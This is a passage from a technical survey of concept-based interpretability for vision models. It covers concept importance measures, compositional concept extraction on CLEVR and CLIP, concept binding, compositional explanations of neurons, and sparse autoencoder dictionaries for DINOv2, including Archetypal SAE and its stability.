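Recent methods use different measures of importance. *FACE* uses Sobol indices and cites CRAFT's comparison with TCAV as the reason. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* uses integrated gradients with a zero baseline and obtains one value for each concept and class. *ConSim* relies on the theorem about the penultimate layer and uses gradient times input because it is simple and fast.

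A more radical option is to build a network whose concept contributions can be calculated exactly instead of estimated. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) places a sparse autoencoder inside an image classifier, so that the later layers receive only the concepts. The classifier uses B-cos layers, which multiply their input by weights that depend on that input. For any one image, the layers after the autoencoder are therefore equivalent to a single weighted sum of the concepts, and the concepts' contributions add up exactly to the logit, even when the concepts come from an early layer. In the paper's main example, an early-layer concept for the colour yellow contributes 4.3% of the logit for school bus.

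Parchami-Araghi and colleagues report that these contributions outperform existing approximate measures of importance. The main drawback is that the method requires training a special network, so it can't explain an ordinary one that is already in use. Also, contributions can add up exactly to the class score and still divide credit between substitutes in different ways. The class score for the police van is a weighted sum whose weights depend on the input, and for this photograph they are 1, 0 and 0.2. The resulting contributions add up to 1.2 and give the logo nothing, while the Shapley values also add up to 1.2 but give the logo 0.45.

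*Beyond Heatmaps* (Hossain, Amirli and colleagues, 2026) also makes concepts part of the classifier. Its system, G-CBM, finds between 6 and 16 concepts with NMF and passes them to a small network in which each concept can affect the others. G-CBM ranks each concept by the sum of the absolute derivatives of the predicted class's probability with respect to the concept's features. Taking absolute values drops the derivatives' signs, so a concept that counts against the class can rank as high as one that supports it.

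They tested the ranking on three sets of skin images and on ImageNet photographs of ambulances and recreational vehicles, with a random order for comparison. The areas under the curves were:

| Images | Deletion: ranked | Deletion: random | Insertion: ranked | Insertion: random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HAM10000 (skin) | 0.767 | 0.872 | 0.922 | 0.871 |
| PH2 (skin) | 0.742 | 0.899 | 0.967 | 0.868 |
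| Derm7pt (skin) | 0.611 | 0.770 | 0.861 | 0.766 |
| ImageNet vehicles | 0.706 | 0.855 | 0.941 | 0.863 |

The ranking beat the random order in all eight comparisons, so it contains information about what the classifier uses, but a random order is easy to beat. On PH2, only two of the ten concepts are active in an average image, so any ranking that put the active ones first would do well. PH2 is also small, with 200 images, about 30 of them in the test set. Hossain and colleagues did not compare their measure with occlusion, gradient times input or Sobol indices, so their results don't help in choosing between it and those measures.

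### Images that share a leading concept

Two photographs may get the same label for different reasons, which a class ranking mixes together but importance scores for single images keep separate. Fel and colleagues therefore described each photograph by its list of concept importances, placed photographs with similar lists close together on a two-dimensional map, and coloured each one by its most important concept. Photographs that look different can be neighbours on this map if the same concepts produced their logits.

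For espresso, a ResNet50 had five main groups of images. Its prediction depended on the coffee in the cup in the largest group, and on bubbles and foam, latte art, transparent cups with foam and black liquid, or the handle of the cup in the others. For zucchini, the leading concepts were a zucchini in a vegetable garden, the petals of its flower, slices, the spotted skin and stacked zucchini. These names are the researchers' interpretations of the example images. The handle group is useful to know about because many cups with handles contain no espresso.

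The colours can exaggerate the differences between photographs. If foam contributes 2.01 to one logit and the handle contributes 2.00, the photograph is coloured as foam. Its position on the map is more informative in such cases because it depends on all the concepts.

Fel and colleagues also used the groups to split a concept's importance for a class into two measures. Prevalence is how often the concept comes first, and reliability is the network's accuracy on those images. For lemon, the texture of the peel came first in 90% of the images. A pile of round yellow objects came first in far fewer, and the network classified only 40% of those correctly. Low reliability is a reason to examine a concept, but it doesn't prove that the concept causes the errors, since pictures of piled fruit may be hard to classify for other reasons.

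The same analysis suggested that the network mistook an orange for a lemon because of its peel, and a cathedral roof for a lemon because of its wedge shape. At the penultimate layer, the importance scores show exactly how much each concept added to the lemon logit, except for the part the dictionary missed. The labels "peel" and "wedge" are less certain, and confirming them would require tests with edited pictures, as with ACE's basketball jerseys.

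## Testing whether concepts combine: colours and shapes

A dictionary that lists colours and shapes separately is shorter than one that lists every coloured shape, but it is only useful if the vectors for "red" and "cube" together represent a red cube. Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, call concept vectors compositional if a weighted sum of them, with positive weights, gives the vector for the combined concept:

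v(red cube) = w₁ v(red) + w₂ v(cube)

Researchers found that common discovery methods can return vectors that each represent one concept well but don't represent both concepts when added together. In bird photographs, for example, PCA found one direction for white birds and another for small birds, but the images that scored highest on the sum of the two directions did not show small white birds.

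### Fifteen vectors with known meanings

Testing whether a method finds the right vectors requires knowing what they are. Stein and colleagues therefore took 1,001 images from CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated pictures of simple solids. Each image shows one sphere, cube or cylinder in red, green or blue. They ran the images through CLIP, a 2021 model that turns pictures and captions into vectors, called embeddings. CLIP learns to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings.

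The researchers treated the mean embedding of all red objects as the true vector for red, and did the same for the other colours, the shapes and the nine pairs, which gave 15 vectors. These are estimates, because there is no direct way to check how CLIP represents red.

After subtracting the mean of all the embeddings, they compared the vectors by cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors scaled to length one. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The colour vectors were roughly at right angles to the shape vectors, but not to other colour vectors.

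The colours are not at right angles to each other because of how their vectors are calculated. With equally many images of each colour, subtracting the overall mean makes the vectors for red, green and blue add up to zero, which three vectors at right angles can't do. If they are equally long, each pair has a cosine similarity of −0.5. The right angles between colours and shapes are more informative, because CLIP could have represented redness and roundness along overlapping directions.

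### Why k-means and PCA can miss the colours

A small case shows how a discovery method can go wrong on such data. Suppose an embedding has two numbers. The first is 1 for red and −1 for blue, and the second is 1 for a cube and −1 for a sphere:

- red cube: (1, 1)
- red sphere: (1, −1)
- blue cube: (−1, 1)
- blue sphere: (−1, −1)

The vectors we want are (1, 0) for red, (−1, 0) for blue, (0, 1) for cube and (0, −1) for sphere. Adding red and cube then gives (1, 1), the correct vector for a red cube.

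K-means with four clusters returns the four colour-shape pairs instead. This gives zero error, so separating colours from shapes could not reduce it further. With two clusters, it returns either the colours or the shapes, which fit equally well, but not both.

The variance here is 1 in every direction, so PCA has no preferred direction. Along the colour axis, the four objects lie at 1, 1, −1 and −1. Along the diagonal, they lie at √2, 0, 0 and −√2, and the variance is the same. PCA may therefore return the diagonal, which contrasts the red cube with the blue sphere. Exactly equal variances are unlikely in real data, but nearly equal ones can still produce a direction that mixes colour and shape.

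K-means has a similar problem with CLIP's embeddings of the CLEVR images. Stein and colleagues measured how well each method's best vector detects each concept, as the chance that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5. K-means, Semi-NMF and dictionary learning (which rebuilds each embedding from a few vectors) all reached at least 0.99 for the three shapes but only 0.75 to 0.84 for the colours. K-means also had vectors for individual colour-shape pairs, and seven of the nine scored above 0.99. PCA did better than the small case suggests, with at least 0.97 for every colour and shape.

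### Compositional Concept Extraction

Stein and colleagues' own method, Compositional Concept Extraction (CCE), looks for a whole attribute at a time, such as colour. It works as follows:

1. Start with a random subspace of a chosen dimension, and project all the embeddings onto it.
2. Cluster the projected embeddings by direction, using a version of k-means.
3. Keep the clusters fixed and adjust the subspace slightly, so that the clusters become tighter and further apart.
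4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the result stops changing. The cluster centres are the concepts of one attribute.
5. Remove this subspace from the embeddings, and start again to find the next attribute.

Step 3 uses the silhouette score. For one image, let *a* be the average distance to the other images in its cluster, and *b* the average distance to those in the nearest other cluster:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

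In the small case, with many images at each of the four points and two clusters, the colour axis has an average silhouette of 1, because all red objects fall on one point and all blue objects on another. The diagonal's average is only 0.75. The silhouette therefore favours the colour and shape axes over the diagonal, while variance does not. If CCE finds colour first, removing that axis moves the red cube and the blue cube to the same point, (0, 1). Only shape is left, so CCE finds it next.

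Clusters that look good in a subspace may not exist in the full space, so step 3 also rewards agreement between the cluster centres in the subspace and those in the full space. Without this term, the average similarity to the true vectors on CLEVR fell from 0.99 to 0.78.

The method needs more guidance than k-means or PCA. The analyst has to choose the number of attributes and the number of concepts in each. For CLEVR the researchers set three concepts per attribute, which is the true number. CCE also forces every attribute to be at right angles to the others, even if the network doesn't represent them that way. It is sensitive to imbalanced data, and the more red images the researchers removed, the less the discovered "red" resembled the true one. CCE is also slower than k-means. It took about three minutes on CLEVR, where k-means took 0.02 seconds, and about two hours on 10,015 skin images,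 where k-means took three seconds.

### Predicting pairs from single concepts

If concepts combine by addition, a linear model should be able to detect red cubes from an image's scores for "red" and "cube". Stein and colleagues trained such a model for each pair of concepts and measured its average precision, which is 1 if every image showing both concepts ranks above every other image. They used the CLEVR images and 261 bird photographs from the CUB dataset, each labelled with one of three colours and one of three sizes. In their tables, "ACE" means k-means on embeddings of whole images, rather than on the image segments ACE uses.

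| Vectors | CLEVR | Birds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True vectors | 1.000 | 0.808 |
| CCE | 1.000 | 0.648 |
| PCA | 0.981 | 0.663 |
| Dictionary learning | 0.891 | 0.650 |
| ACE | 0.834 | 0.651 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.780 | 0.629 |
| Random vectors | 0.568 | 0.445 |

CCE matches the true vectors on CLEVR, but PCA is close behind. On the birds, PCA, ACE and dictionary learning all score slightly above CCE, though the gaps for ACE and dictionary learning are smaller than the variation between runs, so they don't establish that either method is better than CCE. CCE therefore had no advantage on this test with real photographs, even though the true vectors scored well above it.

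PCA scores high on CLEVR partly because of a weakness in the test. The linear model learns its own weights, so it can compensate for vectors that point in the wrong directions. In the small case, it could identify all four pairs from the two diagonals, although neither diagonal stands for a colour or a shape.

### Rebuilding embeddings

The other test leaves less room for compensation. It rebuilds each image's embedding as a weighted sum of the vectors for its labelled concepts, using the best non-negative weights, and measures the average distance between the rebuilt and original embeddings, where lower is better.

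| Vectors | CLEVR | Birds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True vectors | 3.162 | 0.462 |
| CCE | 3.163 | 0.459 |
| Dictionary learning | 3.367 | 0.498 |
| ACE | 3.474 | 0.496 |
| PCA | 3.684 | 0.472 |
| Semi-NMF | 3.716 | 0.495 |
| Random vectors | 4.925 | 0.545 |

Here CCE does best among the discovery methods on both sets. On the birds it scores slightly better than the true vectors, which is possible because a mean embedding isn't necessarily the best vector for rebuilding individual images.

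The distances also show that these concepts cover little of an embedding. Compared with random vectors, the true vectors reduce the distance by 36% on CLEVR and by 15% on the birds. The CLIP embeddings of bird photographs differ mostly because of things other than the bird's colour and size.

CCE's clearest advantage was how closely its vectors matched the true ones. On CLEVR, their average cosine similarity was 0.992, while no other method exceeded 0.745. On the birds, CCE's lead was much smaller, at 0.770 against 0.719 for ACE. The researchers repeated the CLEVR tests on a vision transformer and a ResNet-50. CCE again predicted pairs perfectly on the transformer, where PCA scored 0.90, but on the ResNet-50 it scored 0.92 to PCA's 0.90.

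CLEVR suits CCE unusually well because it has clean attributes and every combination of them. The full CUB collection has no labels for some of the concepts CCE found, so Stein and colleagues could only inspect examples. Adding the vector for "birds in hands", a concept CCE discovered, to the vector for "white birds" brought up images of white birds in hands. In ImageNet photographs, "dogs" plus "sleeping" gave sleeping dogs. Another sum combined "Waterfront Structures and Transportation" with "Outdoor Activities and Wildlife", but GPT-4o, the language model that named these concepts from their top images, labelled the result "British Heritage and Infrastructure", which is hard to see as a combination of the two.

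A classifier that identified bird species from CCE's concept scores was 76.5% accurate, compared with 75.8% for Semi-NMF and 72.7% for PCA. If concepts that combine well are more useful for classification, the benefit here was small.

### What the theorem proves

Stein and colleagues also prove that vectors for concepts from different attributes will be nearly at right angles. They assume that the vector for each pair, such as red cube, is an independent random draw from a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction. In a space with many dimensions, two such vectors are almost always nearly at right angles. The vector for red is the average over the red pairs, and the vector for cube is the average over the cube pairs. They show that these averages are also nearly at right angles after centring.

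The theorem assumes that the vectors for combinations such as red cube and red sphere are independent. If they are, they share no component for red, and "red" is just the average of unrelated vectors. If nine random vectors were placed in a three-by-three grid in any order, the centred row averages would still be nearly at right angles to the column averages. So the theorem can't explain why CLIP's colours and shapes combine.

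Random vectors for the pairs don't combine well either. In a three-by-three grid, the sum of the row and column averages accounts for only about half of the variance between the nine vectors, and in a ten-by-ten grid for about 18%. The paper claims that each pair is approximately a sum of its parts, but its argument shows only that a pair correlates with its own parts and not with others.

According to another theorem in the paper, which does not rely on random vectors, concepts combine if colour vectors are at right angles to shape vectors and each vector ranks all images with its concept above all images without it. The proof does not account for images that contain only one of the two concepts. Suppose a red sphere scores 0.5 on red and 0.3 on sphere, while a red cube scores 0.9 on red and 0 on sphere. Both vectors may still rank their own concepts perfectly, but the red cube has the higher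 total, 0.9 against 0.8, so the sum ranks it above the red sphere for "red sphere". CCE guarantees the right angles, but researchers still have to test on data whether its concepts combine.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, give a better argument for concept directions being at right angles, one that doesn't depend on randomness. They assume that a linear classifier can learn a concept from some combinations and recognise it in all the others, and that it gives the same probabilities whichever suitable combinations it trained on. For concepts with two values each, they prove that every embedding must then be a sum of one vector per concept, and that changes to different concepts must move the embedding in directions at right angles to each other.

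A slanted version of the small case shows why. The red cube is at (0, 0), the blue cube at (2, 0), the red sphere at (1, 1) and the blue sphere at (3, 1). Each position is still the sum of a colour part and a shape part, but the colour and shape directions aren't at right angles. The classifier separates red from blue with the widest possible gap, a solution that standard training approaches. If it trains without the blue sphere, its boundary is the line x − y = 1, and it classifies the blue sphere correctly. If it trains without the red sphere, its boundary is x = 1, and the red sphere lies exactly on it. If the red and blue spheres are instead at (0, 1) and (2, 1), the directions are at right angles and the boundary is x = 1 whichever object is missing from training.

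Real networks won't meet the demand for identical probabilities exactly, as the researchers acknowledge, so the theorem describes an ideal.

### Colours and shapes in newer models

The same paper measured how close existing models come to this ideal. The models included CLIP, SigLIP (which, like CLIP, learns from images and captions) and three generations of DINO, which learns from images alone. The test images were computer-generated or tightly controlled, with known combinations of properties such as shape, size, colour and position.

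In the trained models, the average similarity was 0.09 to 0.12 between directions for different concepts and 0.53 to 0.55 between directions for the same concept. In an untrained network, the average between different concepts was 0.32. Having many dimensions is therefore not enough to make the directions perpendicular in a real network, and training seems to bring them closer to perpendicular. This result supports Stein and colleagues' observation about CLIP better than their theorem does.

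Adding the vectors worked less well. Uselis and colleagues kept only the part of each embedding that linear classifiers use to recognise the concepts, but sums of concept vectors still accounted for only about 40% to 60% of its variance, against 12% to 42% for an untrained network. Models whose embeddings were closer to sums were also better at recognising concepts in new combinations. The researchers calculated the concept vectors from labels and didn't run CCE, so CCE's success on CLEVR has still been shown only for a few older models.

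### Two objects in one picture

Stein and colleagues note that some combinations are not sums, such as "hot dog", whose meaning doesn't come from "hot" and "dog". They add that their definition ignores nesting, so it can't distinguish a "(small blue) car" from a "small (blue car)".

A more common failure occurs when a picture contains two objects. In the original small case, a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere has the concepts red, cube, blue and sphere, and so does a picture of a blue cube and a red sphere. The four vectors add up to (0, 0) for both pictures, so the sum doesn't show which object is red. Keeping track of which properties belong to the same object is called the binding problem. This failure can't show up in Stein and colleagues' CLEVR images because each contains only one object.

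In *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?*, Lewis, Nayak and colleagues (2022) tested whether CLIP can match colours to the right shapes. For each picture, CLIP had to choose the correct label from five, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. With one object, CLIP was right 92.4% of the time. With two objects, such as a red cube and a yellow sphere, the wrong labels included "red sphere" and "yellow cube", and accuracy fell to 31.4%.

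The researchers call this close to chance, but it is even closer to the score of a model that recognised every colour and shape without knowing which ones go together. Such a model could rule out labels that mention something absent. It would then usually have to guess among the correct label and the two swapped ones, and would be right about a third of the time. The errors fit this account, since only 1.5% of them had both the colour and the shape wrong.

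Further training on the task didn't help CLIP with new combinations. It reached 86.9% on the combinations it trained on but 0.25% on new ones. These results cover one model and simple synthetic scenes, and the paper says newer models may do better.

CLIP's embeddings do, however, contain information about which colour goes with which shape. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports that this information is present within the image embeddings and within the text embeddings, but is lost when CLIP matches images to text. To examine how image embeddings store it, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, estimated a vector for each object, such as "red cube", by averaging the embeddings of scenes that contain it. Sums of two object vectors accounted for 83% of the variance among CLIP's embeddings of two-object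 CLEVR scenes, and 88% among DINOv2's.

The object vectors contain more than the objects' colours and shapes. When the researchers subtracted the vectors for individual concepts from CLIP's image embeddings, a linear classifier's accuracy at recognising those concepts fell from 94% to 5%, but it still recognised whole objects 85% of the time. Subtracting the object vectors reduced both accuracies to 2% or less. A cluster for "red cube" may therefore capture the part of the embedding that keeps "red" and "cube" together, which a dictionary of separate colours and shapes would leave out, so such a cluster is not always a failure to find the two concepts.

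One way to represent that part is to multiply concepts as well as add them. In the small case, each object gets a third number, the product of the first two. It is 1 for the red cube and the blue sphere, and −1 for the red sphere and the blue cube. The scene with a red cube and a blue sphere now adds up to (0, 0, 2), and the scene with the colours swapped adds up to (0, 0, −2).

Uselis and colleagues found that models can learn something like this. They trained small models from scratch on synthetic scenes, mostly given as lists of symbols instead of pictures. With enough variety in training, these models recognised unseen objects almost perfectly, and formulas with products predicted the models' embeddings well. The same kind of formula recovered almost none of the objects from the embeddings of CLIP or DINOv2. In those models, no simple rule seems to give the vectors for both a red cube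 and a red sphere. No existing set of real photographs has all the combinations such a test needs, so it is unclear how far these findings hold outside synthetic scenes.

### Logical formulas for single neurons

Concepts can also be combined with the logical operators AND, OR and NOT. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, used such formulas to describe what a neuron detects. They used photographs in which people had labelled the pixels by scene, object, part and colour. For each neuron, they marked the pixels where its activation was in the top 0.5%, then searched for the formula satisfied by the most similar set of pixels. They measured similarity by intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If they marked 100 pixels and 150 satisfied the formula, with 50 in common, the IoU would be 50/200 = 0.25.

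A formula of this kind can bind properties by location. "Red AND cube" requires both labels on the same pixel, so it matches a red cube but not a red sphere beside a blue cube. However, people supplied the labels, so the formula isn't evidence that the network binds colours to shapes in the same way.

Mu and Andreas applied the method to the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 that recognises scenes. The best single label for one neuron was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula with ten concepts raised the IoU to 0.17 and described sports fields in general, except football fields. Another neuron matched "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". They inspected 128 neurons and judged that 69% detected a meaningful combination, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated things.

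On average, formulas with up to ten concepts raised the IoU from 0.059 to 0.099. This is a large relative gain, but most of the area covered by either set still lies outside the overlap. Part of the gain is automatic, since a longer formula can always fit at least as well as a shorter one. The vocabulary also limits what the formulas can describe. One neuron matched "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" because it detected vertical rails, which the photographs had no label for.

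*CoSy* (2024) notes that the method needs images with labelled regions and mainly suits convolutional networks. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) extends the method to lower ranges of activation, because a formula for the strongest activations may not describe the rest. Mu and Andreas's search also keeps only the ten best formulas at each length, so it can miss the best one overall. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) proposes a search that is certain to find it.

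## Finding concepts with sparse autoencoders: Archetypal SAE and DINOv2

Most of the methods described so far produce short lists of concepts, such as CRAFT's 25 for each class. Since about 2024, researchers studying large vision models have increasingly used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to learn one dictionary of thousands of concepts for the whole network. An SAE is a small network that rebuilds each activation from a few of the dictionary's entries.

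One reason for the larger dictionaries is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Under the linear representation hypothesis, each concept has its own direction in the network's activation space. In a space with 768 dimensions, at most 768 directions can all be at right angles to each other, but many more can be nearly at right angles, since two random directions typically miss a right angle by only about 2°. A network could therefore represent thousands of concepts with little interference, as long as only a few are present in any one patch. If it does, a dictionary needs many more entries than the layer has neurons.

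Work on InceptionV1 provides some evidence for this. Olah and colleagues had found a family of neurons in the network that detect curves at different orientations, but the family had gaps. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on the network's early layers and found additional curve detectors that filled some of the gaps. These detectors were presumably spread over several neurons, so examining neurons one at a time could not reveal them.

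The other reason for using SAEs is that they can learn from small batches of data, with the same software used to train the vision models. Ordinary NMF can't handle the negative activations of transformers. Semi-NMF can, but its usual algorithms don't learn from small batches. That is a problem for DINOv2, a transformer trained on unlabelled photographs, because one pass through ImageNet's training set produces more than 250 million patch activations.

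### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder, which computes the concept scores, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from them. For an activation *a*, the score of entry *i* is

u_i = ReLU(e_i · (a − b))

and the rebuilt activation is

â = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + b

Here e_i is a list of weights for detecting the concept, v_i is its concept vector, and *b* is a constant that all entries share. Training adjusts all three to reduce the squared error ‖a − â‖².

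These equations alone allow many scores to be positive at once, so an SAE needs a way to keep most of them at zero. The oldest common solution adds a penalty, λ(u₁ + u₂ + …), to the error. The penalty also shrinks the scores that stay positive. If an activation is exactly 2 times a concept vector of length one, the score u that minimises (2 − u)² + λu is 2 − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the score is 1.8 instead of 2.

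A TopK SAE avoids this by keeping only the *k* highest scores for each activation and setting the rest to zero. But a patch of plain sky then gets as many concepts as a patch of a crowded street. BatchTopK sets the total number of scores to keep across a batch, so some activations can use more concepts than others. JumpReLU sets any score below a learned threshold to zero.

For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and a TopK SAE has four concepts, with *k* = 1. The concept vectors are (1, 0) for wheel, (0.6, 0.8) for window, (−0.8, 0.6) for grass and (0, −1) for sky. To keep the numbers simple, let *b* be zero and each e_i equal v_i. A patch with the activation (1.3, 1.5) goes through these steps:

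1. The dot products with the four vectors are 1.3, 1.98, −0.14 and −1.5.
2. ReLU turns the negative values into zero, leaving 1.3 for wheel and 1.98 for window.
3. TopK keeps only the window score.
4. The decoder returns 1.98 × (0.6, 0.8) ≈ (1.19, 1.58), with a squared error of about 0.02.

Without the third step, the result would be (2.49, 1.58), with a squared error of about 1.4. The wheel scored 1.3 only because its vector points in a similar direction to the window's. Sparsity also lets us distinguish four concepts with two neurons. If two concepts could be active at once, the activation (1.2, 1.6) could mean either a window scoring 2, or a wheel scoring 3.33 together with grass scoring 2.67.

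An SAE's encoder computes the scores for a new patch directly, so drawing heatmaps doesn't require CRAFT's implicit differentiation. However, the encoder may not find the best scores for a given dictionary.

The analyst chooses the number of entries in the dictionary, so a dictionary of 32,000 concepts is not evidence that the network has 32,000 concepts. When there are spare entries, an SAE may split one concept across several of them.

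### Finding out what an entry means

As with other discovery methods, people interpret an SAE entry by looking at its highest-scoring images and the patches where it is active. This way, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found DINOv2 entries in *Archetypal SAE* for the shadows of dogs, the edges of petals, and barbers but not their customers.

Inspecting 100,000 entries by hand is impractical, so researchers often have another model propose the names. In *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026) did this for LLaVA-NeXT, a model that answers questions about images, using an SAE with 131,072 entries. For each entry, they took the five images with the highest average scores and blacked out the patches where the entry was inactive. A larger model then proposed a name from these images and their questions and answers. It also proposed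 a name from the five texts that activated the entry most.

Among the first 5,000 entries, they counted 2,291 textual concepts, 470 visual ones and 132 shared by images and text. An entry counted as shared if its two names were similar enough, by two measures, to pass a cut-off of 0.8. A cut-off of 0.7 would give 223 shared concepts, and 0.9 only 23. The result therefore shows that some entries respond to the same thing in images and text, but not how common such entries are.

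To check the visual names, Lanza and colleagues used CLIP to compare each set of images with all the proposed names. The right name came first for 45% of the sets and was in the top five for 79%. An earlier method, which gave the naming model no questions or answers, reached 15% and 31%. But the check used the same images from which the names were generated, so it doesn't show whether a name would fit new images.

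A shared dictionary also lets researchers compare a network before and after a change. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (2024) applies this idea to CLIP and to MaPLe, a method of adapting CLIP to new tasks, and finds that adaptation remaps visual concepts selectively.

### Two runs, two dictionaries

Training an SAE starts from random weights, and different starting weights can lead to different dictionaries. To measure the difference, Fel and colleagues paired each concept vector from one run with one from another, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. This average is the stability score:

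stability = highest average of cos(v_i, v′_j) over all one-to-one pairings

Suppose one run finds (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another finds (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The best pairing matches the two copies of (0, 1), with a similarity of 1, and pairs (1, 0) with (0.6, 0.8), with a similarity of 0.6. The stability is the average of the two similarities, 0.8.

The Archetypal SAE paper compared six methods on DINOv2, using dictionaries of 2,000 concepts in which about 90% of the scores were zero. The training runs used the same photographs and differed only in their random starting point. The table also gives the share of activation variance each method reconstructs and the average distance from a concept vector to the nearest real activation (1 minus the cosine similarity).

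| Method | Variance reconstructed | Stability | Distance from real activations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAE with a penalty | 83.9% | 0.710 | 0.451 |
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.542 | 0.551 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 89.9% | 0.539 | 0.551 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.925 | 0.430 |
| Convex-NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 | 0.087 |
| Relaxed Archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.927 | 0.060 |

The ordinary SAEs reconstruct activations much better than the two NMF variants but are much less stable. Fel and colleagues say that a stability of about 0.5 means, as a first approximation, that half of the concepts reappear in the second run and the other half are new. The average alone can't show this, because it would also be 0.5 if every vector had a counterpart 60° away. In the paper's example, the second most important concept for "rabbit" in one run had no close counterpart in the other, where the best match had a similarity of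 0.58.

An unstable dictionary can still be correct. Some concepts vary continuously, such as hue, which runs in a circle from red through green and blue back to red. One SAE might cover the circle with entries for red, green and blue, and another with entries for orange, turquoise and purple. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues suggest in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) that this could explain much of the instability, because several sets of entries can cover the same curved structure equally well. Their evidence comes mainly from language models and synthetic data, so it is uncertain how much of DINOv2's instability this explains.

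### Archetypal SAE: concepts as averages of real activations

An ordinary SAE can place a concept vector anywhere, including far from any activation the network has produced. Archetypal SAE requires each vector to be a weighted average of real activations, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. For example, with the activations (4, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2), weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give the concept vector (2, 1). No allowed weights give (−1, 3), which an ordinary SAE could use.

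Averaging over hundreds of millions of activations would require too many weights, so Fel and colleagues first reduce them to 32,000 k-means centres, c₁, c₂ and so on. These centres are themselves averages, so they miss the most extreme activations, and some concept vectors become impossible to build. The relaxed version therefore adds a small correction r_i, whose length can't exceed a limit δ:

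v_i = w_i1 c₁ + w_i2 c₂ + … + r_i, with |r_i| ≤ δ

The SAE learns the weights and the corrections, and the centres stay fixed. The rest of the SAE is unchanged, so the method works with TopK or any other way of enforcing sparsity.

The relaxed Archetypal SAE is more stable than the TopK SAE it builds on (0.927 compared with 0.542) and reconstructs almost as well, explaining 89.3% of the variance compared with 89.5%. However, about 2% of its entries are never active.

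Fel and colleagues also tested whether the methods found the right concepts, using collages of four objects drawn from a known set of nine to 20 kinds. For each kind of object, they looked for the entry that best predicted whether it was in the image. On DINOv2's activations, the relaxed version was right 94.5% of the time, Semi-NMF 83.0% and the TopK SAE 81.4%. The TopK SAE did rather poorly, since always answering "absent" would be right between 56% and 80% of the time on average, depending on the number of kinds. The test gave each method exactly as many entries as there were kinds of object, which is very different from finding thousands of unknown concepts.

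### How much stability comes from the starting point

Archetypal SAE's stability may come simply from its initialisation rather than from the averaging. In the published code, each concept vector starts as one of the k-means centres. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) points out that both runs in each comparison used the same centres, so their dictionaries were identical before training began, unlike those of the ordinary SAEs.

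To separate the two effects, the same paper adds two controls: an archetypal SAE without the averaging constraint, and an ordinary TopK SAE that starts from the k-means centres. It concludes that the stability largely reflects the shared start and the constraint doesn't make dictionaries settle sooner.

A second criticism is that cosine similarity can make vectors look alike when they all lie far from the origin in the same direction. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a similarity of 0.98, although they lie on opposite sides of their average, (10, 0). The main criticism doesn't depend on this one.

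The objection to the experiment is convincing, because the comparison can't show what the constraint contributes if only one method's runs share a starting point. An analyst who needs the same dictionary twice can still get it by reusing the centres. But the two runs would then tend to agree anyway, so their agreement is weak evidence that the concepts belong to the network. The criticism doesn't directly affect the collage test, which doesn't compare runs, though a good starting point may have helped there too.

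*Aligned Training* (2026), written partly by the same researchers, proposes a different way to make SAEs more stable. The stability test used a language model, so it remains unclear whether the method helps with vision models.

### A dictionary of 32,000 concepts for DINOv2

The largest study of DINOv2's concepts, *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025), used an archetypal SAE to learn 32,000 concepts from 1.4 million ImageNet photographs, about 42 concepts for each of the layer's 768 dimensions. DINOv2 divides a photograph into 256 patches and adds five positions that don't correspond to any place in it. One summarises the image, and the other four, called registers, are spares that the network can use for any information. Each of the 261 positions has its own activation, which the SAE rebuilds from eight concepts on average. The rebuilt activations account for more than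 88% of the variance in the originals.

DINOv2 was trained without labels, so it has no classes. To use it for a task, people train a linear model on its activations. Fel and colleagues examined linear models for classifying images, segmenting them by labelling each region, and estimating how far away things are. They measured each concept's importance by gradient times input, averaged over the data, which is one of the optimal measures for linear models.

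Classification used concepts from across the dictionary, while segmentation and depth estimation used fewer. The researchers think this is likely because the classifier has more outputs. For each task, the 100 most important concept vectors were more similar to each other than randomly chosen entries were.

All of the top 50 concepts for segmentation were active along the outlines of objects, such as an animal's ears or the edge of a tower. This makes sense because segmentation requires finding where one thing ends and another begins.

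The depth concepts took more work to identify, so Fel and colleagues altered photographs to weaken particular cues, for example by blurring away shadows or smoothing textures while preserving outlines, and recorded how the scores changed. Most of the concepts fell into three groups, which responded to converging lines, shadows, and transitions between fine detail and blur, though some responded to several cues. Painters use the same cues to suggest depth, and DINOv2 learned them without any information about distance.

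Hundreds of concepts were active only in the registers. They seem to describe properties of the whole image, such as lighting, motion blur or wide-angle lens distortion. A segment-based method such as ACE would have difficulty finding them.

### Concepts that are active away from the object

For rabbits, foxes, cats and a range of other classes, one of the most important concepts for classification was active almost everywhere except on the animal. An analyst who saw its heatmap would probably conclude that the classifier relied on the background.

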